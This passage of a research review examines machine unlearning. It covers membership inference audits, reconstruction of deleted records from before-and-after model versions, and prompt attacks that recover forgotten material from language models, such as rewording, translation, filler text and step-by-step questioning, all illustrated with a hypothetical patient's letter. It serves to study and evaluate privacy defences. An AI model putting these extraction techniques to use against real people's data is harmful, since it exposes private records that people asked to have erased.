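5. Measure the released model's loss on her letter and compare the heights of the two curves at that value.

For image classifiers, the attack replaces the loss with the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct class, rescaled as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $o$ is the value observed on the released model, the estimated probability that the record was forgotten is

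$$p_{\text{forgotten}}=\frac{N(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{N(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+N(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}$$

Here $N$ is the height of a Gaussian curve, $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation for the models that forgot the record, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are those for the models that never saw it. The attacker guesses that the model forgot the record if the result is above one half.

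Suppose Vogt's letter has an average loss of 3.0 on shadow models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and 3.2 on shadow models that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The released model's loss on the letter is 3.02, which is 0.2 standard deviations from the first mean and 1.8 from the second. At that loss, the normal curves for the two groups have heights of 3.91 and 0.79. The ratio is about 5 to 1, so the estimated probability that the model once trained on her letter is 83%.

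In theory, no test is more powerful than one that compares likelihoods in this way, but only if the attacker knows the true distributions over whole models. U-LiRA reduces each model to a single number and assumes that those numbers follow a Gaussian. Hayes and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. In an artificial example, the forgotten record's values formed two humps with the same mean and spread as the values for an unseen record. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while an attack that followed the actual shape of the data reached nearly 80%. For one real photograph, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%. A poor score from U-LiRA can therefore mean that the Gaussian assumption was wrong.

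### What the stronger attack found in image classifiers

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Every forget set contained 200 photographs from the same class. Half of the unlearned models served as shadow models and the other half as targets. For each photograph in the class, the attacker had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never seen it.

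Before any unlearning, the simple population attack and U-LiRA were both right over 78% of the time. The two most successful unlearning methods were SCRUB and a method that fine-tunes on retained data while pushing many weights towards zero. Both brought the simple attack's accuracy below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the simple attack scored 55%, U-LiRA would score between 60% and 65%.

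The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a developer who only wants to choose between two methods may only need the attack that needs less compute. However, that attack's score is a poor estimate of how much either method leaks.

Averages also hid large differences between photographs. Every unlearning method made some of the forgotten photographs easier to identify. Someone who asks for erasure could therefore end up more exposed than if they had never asked, even when the method helps most people in the forget set.

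### Over-unlearning and the problem of when to stop

Over-unlearning is one way this happens. Suppose the company keeps unlearning Vogt's letter until the models that forgot it average a loss of 3.6 on it, while models that never saw it still average 3.2. If the released model's loss is 3.55, U-LiRA favours "forgotten" by about 400 to 1. An attacker who looks only for unusually low losses would call her letter safe.

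Hayes and colleagues observed this in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 of their own. A hundred of these were random strings of characters, a hundred contained invented private information such as a person's salary, and a hundred gave false answers to simple questions. After 15 passes over the data, the model could reproduce all 300 additions. They then tried to remove one group at a time, by gradient ascent or by further training on retained data alone.

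U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below about 80% for the private information or the false answers. The attack became much less accurate only for the random strings, after two passes of training on retained data, when the unlearned model's losses on them overlapped with those of models that had never seen them. From the third pass onwards the losses moved apart again in the opposite direction, and by the tenth the attack was as successful as before unlearning. A developer who stopped after two passes would have reported much better protection than one who stopped after ten.

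Records in the same forget set reach the right loss at different times, so there may be no single good point to stop unlearning. SCRUB's rewinding step uses only the average error across the forget set. That average can be correct even when one record is under-unlearned and another is over-unlearned, but U-LiRA tests each record separately.

To fix this, Hayes and colleagues tried stopping separately for each of the random strings. They dropped a string from the unlearning batches as soon as its probability fell to the average for models that had never seen it, and ended the run when more than half the strings had dropped out. Many of the dropped strings kept losing probability, probably because the model was learning that random strings in general are unlikely. U-LiRA was still right over 75% of the time. The attempt was fairly crude, so it doesn't rule out a better schedule, but it shows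 that a developer can't treat the records in a forget set as independent.

The result of a membership inference test also depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one photograph in 100 models that differed only in the order of the training batches. U-LiRA gave an average probability above 90% that the photograph had been in training, yet it was wrong about ten of the models. A developer who tests only one unlearned model may happen to test one of those ten.

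### People who never asked for erasure

Researchers evaluating unlearning usually ignore the privacy of the retain set, on the assumption that anyone worried can ask for erasure too. Hayes and colleagues ran the attack on retained photographs before and after unlearning and found that several methods increased their exposure. The worst was NegGrad+, their name for gradient difference with a weighting between its two terms, which made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained photographs they examined. SCRUB and the sparsity method each did so on over half.

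This makes sense because these methods train further on the retained data, and extra training tends to make a model memorise more. Erasing Vogt's letter could therefore make it easier to tell that another patient's letter is still in the training data. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy during this extra training. They also tested an attacker who must decide whether a photograph was retained, forgotten or never seen. The attack lost no accuracy, because retained photographs stood out clearly from the other two groups.

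### Privacy and efficacy come apart

U-LiRA, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, compares unlearned models with retrained ones. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that this comparison mixes up two questions. The privacy question is whether someone holding the unlearned model can tell a forgotten record from an unseen one. The efficacy question is whether the unlearned model treats the forgotten record as a retrained model would.

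Suppose unlearning Vogt's letter raises the loss on every clinic letter by 0.5, whether or not the letter was in the training data. An insurer with only the unlearned model can't pick out her letter, because the loss rose just as much on letters outside the training data. Unlearning preserves privacy in this case but fails on efficacy, because a retrained model would have a lower loss on all these letters.

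Their framework, RULI, therefore uses a third kind of shadow model, which never saw the record but did unlearn other data. If $o$ is the value observed for the record, RULI computes

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(o\mid\text{forgotten})}{p(o\mid\text{unseen, model unlearned other data})},\qquad \Psi=\frac{p(o\mid\text{forgotten})}{p(o\mid\text{unseen, model only trained})}$$

$\Lambda$ measures the privacy leak and $\Psi$ measures the failure of efficacy. RULI also fits smooth curves of any shape instead of Gaussians. For the pruning method on CIFAR-10, which removes small weights and then fine-tunes on retained data, the privacy attack was right only 54.4% of the time, while the efficacy test was right 81.1% of the time. A developer who ran only the privacy attack would have thought this model was close to a retrained one.

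The criticism of U-LiRA applies more to Hayes and colleagues' PaLM 2 study than to their CIFAR-10 study. In the CIFAR-10 study, the models trained without a given photograph had also undergone unlearning, so the comparison was already close to $\Lambda$. The comparison models in the PaLM 2 study had not. The attack's high accuracy there is good evidence that the unlearned models differ from retrained ones, but part of it may come from changes in how the unlearned models handle text in general. It may therefore overstate what an attacker could learn about one record from the unlearned model alone.

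RULI also changes the choice of records. Naderloui and colleagues first ran an ordinary membership attack to find vulnerable photographs, which the original model had memorised strongly, and protected ones, which it had barely memorised. They then put both kinds into the forget set and attacked only the vulnerable ones. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, from a single run of each method.

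| Unlearning method | Random records | Vulnerable records, unlearned together with protected ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 22.8% |
| Gradient difference | 4% | 18.5% |

Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging is responsible. Each unlearning step uses the mean gradient of a batch, so the protected photographs weaken the update that the vulnerable ones need. Real deletion requests would also arrive as a mixture, so the test is fair. The table also shows that accuracy on the forget set is a poor measure of privacy. On the mixed forget set, SCRUB missed the retrained model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points and gradient ascent with fine-tuning missed it by 7.75, but gradient ascent with fine-tuning exposed more than twice as many vulnerable records.

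Most of RULI's gain over U-LiRA seems to come from targeting vulnerable photographs. Naderloui and colleagues ran their own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB on random photographs from one class. It was right 53.8% of the time and identified 1.1% of forgotten records at a 1% false positive rate. On vulnerable photographs, the same attack identified 8.6%, compared with 11.8% for the full RULI attack. Against the pruning method, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the same targets.

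The 53.8% is also lower than Hayes and colleagues' results suggest for SCRUB. Their classifiers reached only 73% accuracy on new photographs, while Naderloui and colleagues' shadow models reached at least 88%. The less accurate classifiers may have memorised more of their training data, leaving more for an attacker to find, though the two groups also implemented and tuned the attack differently.

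Naderloui and colleagues kept some vulnerable photographs in the retain set and checked whether the model still classified them correctly. On CIFAR-10, retrained models classified 96% of them correctly, while unlearned models averaged 65%. The pruning method, which looked best for privacy, managed only 45%. It may leak little partly because it makes the model forget unusual examples in general, including those nobody wanted to remove.

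For text, Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, on about 15,000 Wikipedia passages and a set of seven-token sequences. They then unlearned some of these sequences with either NPO or gradient ascent balanced by training on retained text. RULI identified up to 54% of the forgotten sequences at a 1% false positive rate, and leakage was highest after gradient ascent. The exact figure is rather uncertain because the test used only 250 forgotten and 250 unseen sequences, so the 1% limit allowed about two false positives.

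Even with an attack this strong, the reliability of a positive result depends on how likely it was beforehand that the record was in the training data. If the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that Vogt's letter was in the training data, a positive result from an attack with these rates raises the probability to 98%. If the insurer tests strangers, of whom one in a thousand was a patient, a positive result is right only about 5% of the time.

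### Auditing without shadow models

All these per-record attacks require many rounds of training and unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that, for 1,200 target records, RULI takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, and U-LiRA about 270 times as much. *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that trains no extra models.

Their method starts from the model's internal features, the numbers it computes for each input. It collects features for retained records, unseen records and forgotten records, and treats the forgotten group as a mixture of the other two:

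$$F_{\text{forgotten}}\approx(1-\rho)\,F_{\text{retained}}+\rho\,F_{\text{unseen}}$$

The fraction $\rho$ is the estimated degree of forgetting. If one feature averages 10 for retained records, 4 for unseen ones and 5.2 for forgotten ones, then $\rho$ is 0.8. The basic method matches how the features vary together. A more stable version, SMI-M, transforms the features and then compares their averages. Repeatedly sampling the forgotten records gives a range for the estimate. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a run of SMI-M took about four seconds, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes.

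SMI-M gave scores between about 90% and 94% for fully retrained image classifiers, for which the correct score is 100%. In most settings, this was closer to 100% than the results of the membership attacks used for comparison. SCRUB scored between 62% and 78%. The audit can therefore distinguish SCRUB from retraining, but a score of 92% could mean either complete or nearly complete forgetting.

Sun and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error of membership attacks used as audits. The limit includes an extra term because attackers learn from retained and unseen records but then judge forgotten ones. They claim this proves that the attacks suffer from an unavoidable error, but a higher upper limit shows only that the error could be larger. Their objection is also much weaker against U-LiRA and RULI, whose shadow models go through unlearning.

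The bigger limitation for someone like Vogt is that SMI measures forgetting across a group. If the model has forgotten 99 letters and remembers hers perfectly, the true value of $\rho$ is 0.99. Sun and colleagues recommend at least 20 records per class and acknowledge that membership attacks work better on a single record. The mixture also cannot represent over-unlearning. If the feature in the example above fell to 2 for forgotten records, past the value for unseen ones, the best fit between 0 and 1 would be 1, or complete forgetting. Sun and colleagues report that a deliberately faked unlearning run produced an estimate far above 10. An auditor could take such an estimate as a warning, but only if the software doesn't cap it at 1.

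### Why the test is weak for pretrained language models

The language-model results so far come from fine-tuning on small data sets. Hayes and colleagues trained their model on the data 15 times and checked that it had memorised the examples. In pretraining, a model usually sees most documents only once or a few times, among billions of others, so training on a single document has much less effect on the model's loss on that document.

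In the Gaussian example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap of 0.2 between the two means, the best cutoff for Vogt's letter is right 84% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.02, the best cutoff is right only 54% of the time, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives falls from 37% to under 2%. An attack this weak on the original model can't measure whether unlearning improved anything. The few documents that appear many times in the training data, or that the model has memorised for some other reason, may still be easy to detect.

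Training shadow models is the next obstacle. Hayes and colleagues could train them for PaLM 2 only because each one started from the same pretrained model and needed just a short round of fine-tuning. Even so, they had only ten shadow models of each kind to fit their curves to, compared with 128 for the image classifiers. If Vogt's letter had been in the pretraining data, each shadow model trained without it would need its own pretraining run. Naderloui and colleagues say that testing single records may be impractical at this scale, and that existing membership audits may miss some of the ways large language models leak private information.

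Unseen records that otherwise resemble the forgotten ones are also hard to find. Suppose the company compares clinic letters from 2019 with letters written after training ended. The newer letters mention newer drugs, so an attacker could separate the two groups without using the model. A high score would then not show that the model remembers the 2019 letters. For the same reason, Naderloui and colleagues left out tests that remove a whole class of images. MUSE corrects for such differences by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, but this comparison is rarely possible for pretraining data.

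### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack may prove little, as a study of image generators shows. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) removed whole classes of images from several generative models, including male faces from a model trained on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. They then tried to distinguish male faces in the training set from male faces the model had never seen, using a loss-threshold attack, which labels an image as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low.

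The attack's AUC was 0.502 on the original model, which had trained on all those faces, and between 0.501 and 0.509 after unlearning, depending on the method. These scores are almost exactly what guessing would give. Since the attack couldn't detect membership even before unlearning, its failure afterwards is no evidence of forgetting. Mandal and Gottwald conclude only that unlearning did not increase the risk from this particular attack.

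They also fine-tuned the same unlearned models on 20 of the forgotten images. In the single run they report for each method, every unlearned model learned to produce male faces more readily than a model trained only on the retained images. The unlearned models evidently still held information about the forgotten class that the membership attack had not detected.

A failed attack is more informative if the same attack succeeds on the original model. U-LiRA reaches 78% accuracy before unlearning, so a fall to 50% would be evidence that unlearning had removed the signal the attack uses. The developer would still need to check vulnerable records separately and repeat the test on several unlearned models. Even then, the result would apply only to that signal, whereas the formal bounds of certified methods cover every attack.

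A successful membership inference attack doesn't show that anyone could get the model to produce the unlearned text. When Hayes and colleagues over-unlearned the random strings, U-LiRA could identify them because the model now assigned them such low probability. The attacker already had each string and learned only that it had once been in the training data.

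## Leaks that the act of unlearning creates

The membership attacks so far needed only the unlearned model. An attacker who also saved the original model's outputs can compare the two versions, and the comparison can expose a record that neither version reveals on its own. This can work even when the model was retrained from scratch and contains no trace of the deleted data, because the leak comes from the change between versions. A successful before-and-after attack is therefore not evidence that the unlearning was incomplete.

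### Reading the difference

Suppose the company has also trained a classifier that decides which department should handle each clinic letter and returns a confidence score with each answer. Several patients, including Hanne Vogt, ask for erasure, and the company retrains the classifier without their letters. The insurer tests the same three letters before and after the update.

| Letter | Confidence before | Confidence after | Change |
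|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt's, deleted | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.17 |
| Another patient's, retained | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| A third patient's, never in the training data | 0.88 | 0.82 | −0.06 |

The original model gives all three letters similar scores, so those scores alone don't help the insurer tell them apart. The new model's scores differ, but a score of 0.71 might just mean that a letter is unusual. The change in each letter's score from one model to the other is more informative. Confidence in Vogt's letter fell sharply because the new model never trained on it. The retained letter's score barely changed because both models trained on it. The third letter's score depends only on what the model learned from other letters, some of which have been removed from the training data.

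*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of this leak. The attacker trains shadow models on similar data, deletes one record at a time and retrains, then collects the original and retrained models' outputs for deleted and unseen records. The attacker then trains a classifier on these pairs of outputs to distinguish deleted records from unseen ones. Subtracting one output from the other worked best against models that did about as well on new data as on their training data. Giving the classifier both outputs in full worked better against overfitted models, which do much better on their training data.

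In the main tests, Chen and colleagues removed one record from a training set of 5,000. For a decision tree that predicts income, an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing. The before-and-after attack reached 0.882, so deleting the records exposed them to an attack that worked far better. But the same attack's AUC was only 0.511 for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and 0.506 for a simple neural network trained on the income data. Chen and colleagues suggest that trees are so vulnerable because removing one record can change their structure. Their broader claim, that unlearning generally harms the privacy of deleted records, is much better supported for some models than for others.

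Qian, Zhao and colleagues reran this attack on retrained image classifiers in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025). Its AUC was 0.60 on chest X-rays, 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on celebrity photographs, while an ordinary attack stayed close to 0.50. Despite the title, most of their before-and-after tests use image models. They also report that the attack works on a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

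Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b to guess a commenter's age group or income from synthetic comments. Their simplest attacker sees only one score per text and flags the text if the score changes by more than a set amount. In a test on 64 texts with Pythia, using the model's loss as the score, this attacker correctly identified about 28 texts after retraining while making one mistake, but only about 5 after gradient ascent. With a score based on the log-odds of the correct answer, it identified about 4 texts after retraining and 18 after gradient ascent. A developer who tests only one score could easily misjudge which method is safer.

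Approximate methods can also leave residual traces of the removed data, which add to the leak. Du and colleagues looked for these traces in the unlearned model alone, using a version of U-LiRA with deliberately mislabelled texts. A model can hardly learn a false label from other examples, so it is easier to tell whether it trained on that text. After gradient ascent on OPT, this audit identified 17.2% of the unlearned texts at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.6% when U-LiRA used ordinary texts.

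### Records that nobody deleted

A person who requests erasure can also be the attacker. In Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, the attacker asks the company to delete some data and then uses the update to find out who is still in the training set. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attack measures

$$\Delta(x,y)=p_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)$$

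where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. Retained records tend to have values near zero because both models have memorised them, while values for unseen records vary more. The attacker learns the two distributions from shadow models and picks the more likely one for each record.

After the model was retrained without 5% of its training images, the attack distinguished retained from unseen images with 91% to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With confidence scores from only one model, the same method reached 82% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 70% on SVHN. Part of the CIFAR-10 result may be specific to this experiment, because retraining lowered one network's accuracy on new images from 81% to 67%. That drop is surprisingly large after such a small deletion, and it would make unseen images easier to spot. Xue and colleagues attribute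 it to the network's complexity. On SVHN, however, accuracy on new images fell by less than one point, and the second model still improved the attack by about 12 points. Any second training run would probably change predictions on unseen images more than on memorised ones, so a company might cause a similar leak by updating a model for some other reason.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and unseen. One version uses the difference between the two confidence scores to help pick out deleted records, and their sum to help separate retained records from unseen ones. After retraining, the attack correctly sorted 92.5% of images from TinyImageNet, 80.0% from CIFAR-100 and 59.3% from CINIC-10, compared with about 33% for guessing. It also correctly sorted 73.7% of sentences for a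 small language model, but that model was extremely overfitted, classifying 99% of its training sentences correctly and only 46% of new ones.

Fu and colleagues also claim that unlearning exposes retained records to an ordinary attack on a single model. On CIFAR-10, the share of retained images that such an attack recognised as members rose from about 80% before retraining to over 90% afterwards. But this share doesn't reflect how often the attack mislabels non-members as members, so an attack that labelled every image a member would score 100%. Xue and colleagues tested single-model attacks with a measure that includes both kinds of error, and the score rose by less than two points after retraining. The evidence that retraining exposes retained records is therefore much stronger when the attacker has both the original and the retrained model. Hayes and colleagues did find, however, that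 some approximate methods make retained photographs easier to identify from the unlearned model alone.

### Rebuilding the deleted record

A membership attacker must already have the record, but an attacker with the model's weights from before and after a deletion can sometimes recover a deleted record they have never seen. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features.

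Let $\beta^+$ be the weights before the deletion and $\beta^-$ the weights after complete retraining. The deleted record has features $x$ and true value $y$. The matrix $C$ describes how the features vary together in the original training data, with an adjustment for any penalty on large weights. Then

$$C(\beta^+-\beta^-)=(y-x^\top\beta^-)\,x$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record, so the left side is the record multiplied by that unknown error. Regression models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, and the left side's entry for that feature is the error itself. Suppose the features are a patient's age, number of clinic visits and the constant, and the left side is (10.4, 0.8, 0.2). Dividing by 0.2 gives (52, 4, 1), so the deleted patient was 52 and had visited four times.

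The attacker can't calculate $C$ without the training data but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. Bertran and colleagues did this for models that predict income from American survey data and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. An ordinary membership attack on such models did little better than guessing. A person in this data set was therefore fairly safe until they asked for deletion, which could reveal their entire record.

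For other losses, Bertran and colleagues effectively reverse the Newton step that Guo and colleagues use for unlearning. The attacker multiplies the change in weights by the curvature of the loss to estimate the deleted record's gradient, then looks for a record that would produce that gradient. The results are less exact than for linear regression, but the reconstructed images were closer to the deleted ones than the baselines' guesses.

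Reconstructing deleted data from a neural network takes a more indirect search. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from a random image and adjust it until its gradient points in the same direction as the change in weights. In tests by Qian and colleagues, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with the deleted images, where 1 is a perfect match. A baseline without access to the unlearned model reached 0.50 to 0.66.

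Text is harder to reconstruct because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Du and colleagues adjust the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, then convert the result back into words. The attacker has to know the unlearning method, because the attack looks for a text whose removal by that method would change the weights in the observed direction. When the developer unlearned one of 1,000 texts, the attack recovered 66% to 82% of the words from Pythia, depending on the method and data set, and 15% to 47% from OPT. The share of correct word pairs, which reflects word order, was lower, at 32% to 67% for Pythia and 2% to 22% for OPT. These averages don't measure how sensitive the recovered words are. For Vogt, a reconstruction that contained "hepatitis C" and little else would be worse than one that got only the standard phrases right.

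### Who has both models?

Chen and colleagues consider their attacker realistic because anyone can query a hosted model and save the results. But the insurer must have tested Vogt's letter before the deletion, and it can't do that if it becomes interested in her only after the company withdraws the original model. The company may also return only text, without the scores that most of these attacks use. Fu and colleagues point out that commercial platforms such as DataRobot and H2O.ai support model versioning, though that doesn't mean outsiders can query the old versions. Xue and colleagues argue that people who request erasure may need access to both models to check that it happened.

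Attacks are much easier with open weights, because anyone who downloaded the original model can keep it. Du and colleagues note that business partners who receive each new set of weights are in the same position. Unlearning in a later version does little to protect Vogt from someone who still has the original. Comparing the two versions can even reveal which records people wanted to remove.

In most of these experiments, the data for the two versions differ only by the deletion. Real updates often include new data and other changes. Chen and colleagues report that their attack still works when a developer adds and deletes records together, but a new generation of a language model differs from the last in far more ways. Reconstructing one letter from such an update would be much harder than in the published tests.

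### What the defences cost

Fu and colleagues tested three defences against their sorting attack, using retraining as the unlearning method. The developer can return only the predicted label, switch off random parts of the network during training (dropout), or train both models with differential privacy. The table gives the results for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a language model that classifies sentences.

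| Defence | Images the attack sorts correctly | Classifier's accuracy on new images | Sentences the attack sorts correctly | Language model's accuracy on new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Label only | 53.3% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 46.3% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% | 29.4% | 27.8% |

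Differential privacy reduces the attack to about the level of guessing, but it makes the models much less accurate. Xue and colleagues found the same with their attack, reporting a 33% to 43% drop in accuracy. If the company retrains from scratch, the second model reveals nothing more about Vogt's letter because the new training run never used it, so the original ε still applies. But both models were trained on the retained records, so the bound on what the pair reveals about those records can rise to 2ε.

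Returning only the label does not reduce accuracy, and Chen and colleagues found it effective against their own attack. Returning the confidence for just the top answer did not stop the attack. But hiding the scores may not help against an attacker who can send many queries. Qian and colleagues tested two attacks from 2022 that use only labels. The attacker makes small changes to an image and observes when the label changes, which substitutes for the missing confidence score. The two attacks were right 91% and 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, and 63% and 68% of the time on celebrity photographs.

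A company could also process deletions in batches, which should make exact reconstruction harder because the regression formula then gives a weighted sum of all the deleted records. If the records of two patients aged 52 and 30 are deleted together and the retrained model's errors on them are equal, the attacker recovers an age of 41. But Du and colleagues report that they can extend their text reconstruction to batches. Batching may not help against membership inference either. Fu and colleagues varied the forget set from 0.1% to 40% of the training data, and their attack became more accurate as the set grew, probably because a larger deletion changes the model's predictions more. A company with 30 days to act on each request also can't wait long to fill a batch.

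## Recovering forgotten material with prompts

Unlike membership inference, a jailbreak can give the attacker the forgotten content itself. The simplest jailbreaks require only the ability to send prompts. Researchers have recovered most of what some unlearned models had apparently lost, in one case by adding irrelevant text to the question. But many reported recoveries are hard to interpret, because the model may have guessed the answer or worked it out from the prompt.

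### Refusing and not knowing

The company could respond to Hanne Vogt's request by training its model to refuse questions about patients. The date of her treatment would still be in the weights, and a jailbreak would only have to get past the refusal, perhaps by wording the question so that it doesn't seem to be about a patient. A model retrained without her letter wouldn't contain the date, so any date a jailbreak elicited would be right only as often as a guess.

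Xu and colleagues therefore don't accept a refusal as proof of removal. A refusal can even reveal the deletion. If the model refuses to discuss Vogt but makes up treatments for invented patients, the insurer can infer that someone wanted her data removed.

To test whether unlearning removes knowledge, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearned models with one trained to refuse. They trained the refusing model from Zephyr-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and is the method NPO was based on. For questions about dangerous biology, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was correct. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the original model scored 64.4%, the refusing model 27.9%, the RMU model 29.9% and the NPO model 29.5%. Łucki and colleagues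 always took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model could not lower its score just by writing a refusal. Even so, a reader can't tell from these scores which model learned to refuse and which ones were supposed to forget.

### Rewording and translation

A developer trains the model to forget particular texts, and the forgetting may depend on their wording. The simplest test is to ask a question about the forgotten material in a different form. Researchers turn the question into a conversation or a poem, replace the technical terms, translate it, or put unrelated text in front of it.

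Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple prompting raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. They tested RMU and an earlier method called LLMU, and concluded that the information was still in the models. But the figure is a relative increase, and since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a model that improved 18.5-fold must have started at 5.4% or lower. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so a model scoring that low on one is probably failing to name an option at all. A prompt that merely gets it to choose a letter would then produce a large increase without recovering any knowledge.

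Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested for this problem using eight unlearning methods and WMDP's biology questions. After RMU, Zephyr-7B answered with a valid letter only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were correct. Jang and colleagues scored each invalid answer as a guess with a 25% chance of being right, so the overall score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. They also scored answers using the probabilities of the four letters, and the results closely matched the scores from the written answers. They suspect that many of the recoveries reported in earlier work came from fixing the answer format.

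Recovery did look real for one method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). ELM reduced the model's accuracy from 66.5% to around 30%, though nine out of ten of the model's answers had the right format. When Jang and colleagues put filler text in another language before each question, accuracy rose to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The filler was unrelated to the questions, so the answers must have come from the weights. Jang and colleagues don't know why this works, but suggest that the way the model splits the filler into tokens may disrupt the suppression it has learned.

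None of the other methods showed a comparable improvement. The RMU model's general knowledge was close to the original's, so a broad loss of ability does not explain its result. Gradient difference and three other methods also withstood the rewording, but their models had lost general ability, which may partly explain why prompts recovered so little.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) got a less clear result from translation in an earlier study, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They tested Who's Harry Potter, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned in 2023 on text with generic words in place of details from the novels. When prompted in Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still produced less Harry Potter material than the original. But the original also did much worse in those languages than in English, so translation had little knowledge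 to recover.

### Added context and longer conversations

A prompt can also remind the model of the forgotten subject. Lynch and colleagues gave the unlearned model either the opening lines of the first Harry Potter book or a summary of the series, then asked it to continue other passages. They scored the continuations with Eldan and Russinovich's Familiarity metric, for which GPT-4 checks whether the text contains details of the Harry Potter world that weren't in the prompt. Unlearning had lowered this score by 77%, to 0.09. The added context raised it and narrowed the gap to the original model. Two jailbreak prompts from earlier attacks on Llama-2 models had a modest effect.

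Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but a summary still names the main characters and the school. They also did not give the same prompts to a model that had not been trained on the books. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from the weights. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) has the same problem on a smaller scale. It gives unlearned models five examples about the forgotten concept in the prompt and treats a higher score as a sign that the knowledge is still recoverable, but the examples might have taught the model something new.

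In a multi-turn conversation, the context includes earlier prompts and the model's own answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests gradient ascent, NPO and RMU in such conversations, using WMDP's biology and computer security questions. Because these questions are multiple-choice, feedback can raise the score even of a model that is only guessing. If the user says that an answer is wrong and asks again, a model that guesses among the remaining options has a 50% chance of being right by its second attempt and 75% by its third. A higher score in later turns is evidence of recovery only if it exceeds these figures.

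### Step-by-step reasoning

An attacker can also break a forgotten fact into smaller pieces and ask about each one. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a helper model that retains the material. The helper writes out its reasoning about a forbidden question, and each fact in that reasoning becomes the answer to a new question. Human reviewers remove questions that merely mention the subject. The attacker then asks the unlearned model the remaining questions and sorts its replies by whether they state the forgotten fact directly, hint at it, allow someone to infer it, or are irrelevant.

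Sinha and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on Llama and Mistral models. They retrieved forgotten facts with 62.5% of their prompts to a Llama model unlearned with the Who's Harry Potter method. Half of the prompts also revealed that the model failed to produce facts it was supposed to keep.

The 62.5% is a share of prompts rather than facts, and several prompts can lead to the same fact. Some prompts may also contain their own answers. One example in the paper is a yes-or-no question about whether Minerva McGonagall taught Harry Potter Transfiguration, and a model could answer yes without having been trained on the books. Replies from which the fact can only be inferred are even weaker evidence, because the model may have combined facts that the developer meant it to retain.

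Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can leak forgotten material without any such questioning. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No added reasoning steps to TOFU's questions about invented authors and found that unlearning methods that trained only on the final answers left substantial traces of the forgotten material in the steps. A developer who checks only the final answer would miss these traces, but a user who can see the steps could read them.

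### When the prompt supplies the answer

The insurer might tell the model that Vogt finished a twelve-week course of treatment on 31 May 2019 and ask when she began. Any model that can count back twelve weeks could answer 8 March without having read her letter.

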